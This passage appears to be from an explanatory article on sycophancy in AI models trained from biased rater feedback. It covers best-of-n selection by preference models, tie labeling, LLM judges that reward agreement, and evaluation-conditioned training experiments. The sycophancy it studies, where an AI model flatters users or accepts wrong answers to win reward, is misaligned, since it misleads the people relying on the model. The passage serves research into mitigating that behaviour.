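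Better-informed raters would notice more of the quality difference. If they perceived a lead of 2.0 for the correct answer instead of 1.0, but still gave the bonus of 1.5, the bias would no longer decide the outcome. They would choose the wrong answer 38% of the time, and the policy would give it 12% of the time. The experiments show only what perfect information could achieve. On the hardest misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues selected the best of 4,096 responses from a model told to flatter. When the Claude 2 preference model made the selection, about 75% of the selected responses were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always favoured the truth. Wen and colleagues did not vary the skill of their evaluators, and note that most methods for assisting raters have not been tested on subtle, misleading errors.

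Developers can also have raters or experts mark pairs as equally good when they differ only in style. Training on such a tie pulls the two scores together, which reduces the weight on the trait. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) chooses the ties that should reduce this weight most. Like trusted labels, these ties help only if the people who mark them do not share the bias.

Replacing human raters with language models does not guarantee an improvement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that might lead an automated judge to reward agreement. They then trained a small language model with scoring rules that either emphasized or played down these values. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the rules that emphasized them than with the rules that played them down.

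### Describing the evaluator to the model

Another approach keeps the biased feedback but tells the model its source. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) adds a description of the evaluator to each training example. When the model is in use, it is given a description of an ideal evaluator that did not appear in training. Sharma and colleagues had done something similar with a finished preference model. They put a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation it scored, and its choices became less sycophantic.

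The flattering answer shows why this could work. Suppose raters' suggestibility, s, varies and is known, and the wrong answer gets a bonus of 1.5s. Its lead over the correct answer is then 1.5s − 1, which is −0.25 for raters with s = 0.5 and +1.25 for those with s = 1.5. A model that learns this linear relationship can extend it to s = 0, where the correct answer has its true lead of 1.0.

Harris and colleagues tested the method on one-digit additions. A user proposed an answer, and a language model with 7 billion parameters judged whether it was correct. The model earned a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and s for accepting one, with s between 0.5 and 1.5. When the evaluator's suggestibility was stated in training and set to zero afterwards, the rate of wrongly accepted answers was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% after training without these descriptions. Descriptions assigned at random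 gave 47.6%, so the extra text alone did not help. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, of which six succeeded and three remained sycophantic.

This test was easier than learning from raters who all share a bias. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned more than accepting it, so part of the training rewarded honesty and was labeled as such. The model only had to extend a pattern it had already seen, rather than discover the truth from uniformly biased feedback.

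In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained another model only on biased political articles, written from four viewpoints ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and then asked it for unbiased ones. A language model judged 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without descriptions. The original model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the method reversed less than half of the decline. The training articles also included biases on both sides of the unbiased target.

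Both experiments required someone to know the bias, describe it and find evaluators who showed it to different degrees. If all raters have the same bias and nobody has noticed it, every example carries the same description, and the model has no variation it can use to infer what an unbiased rater would choose.
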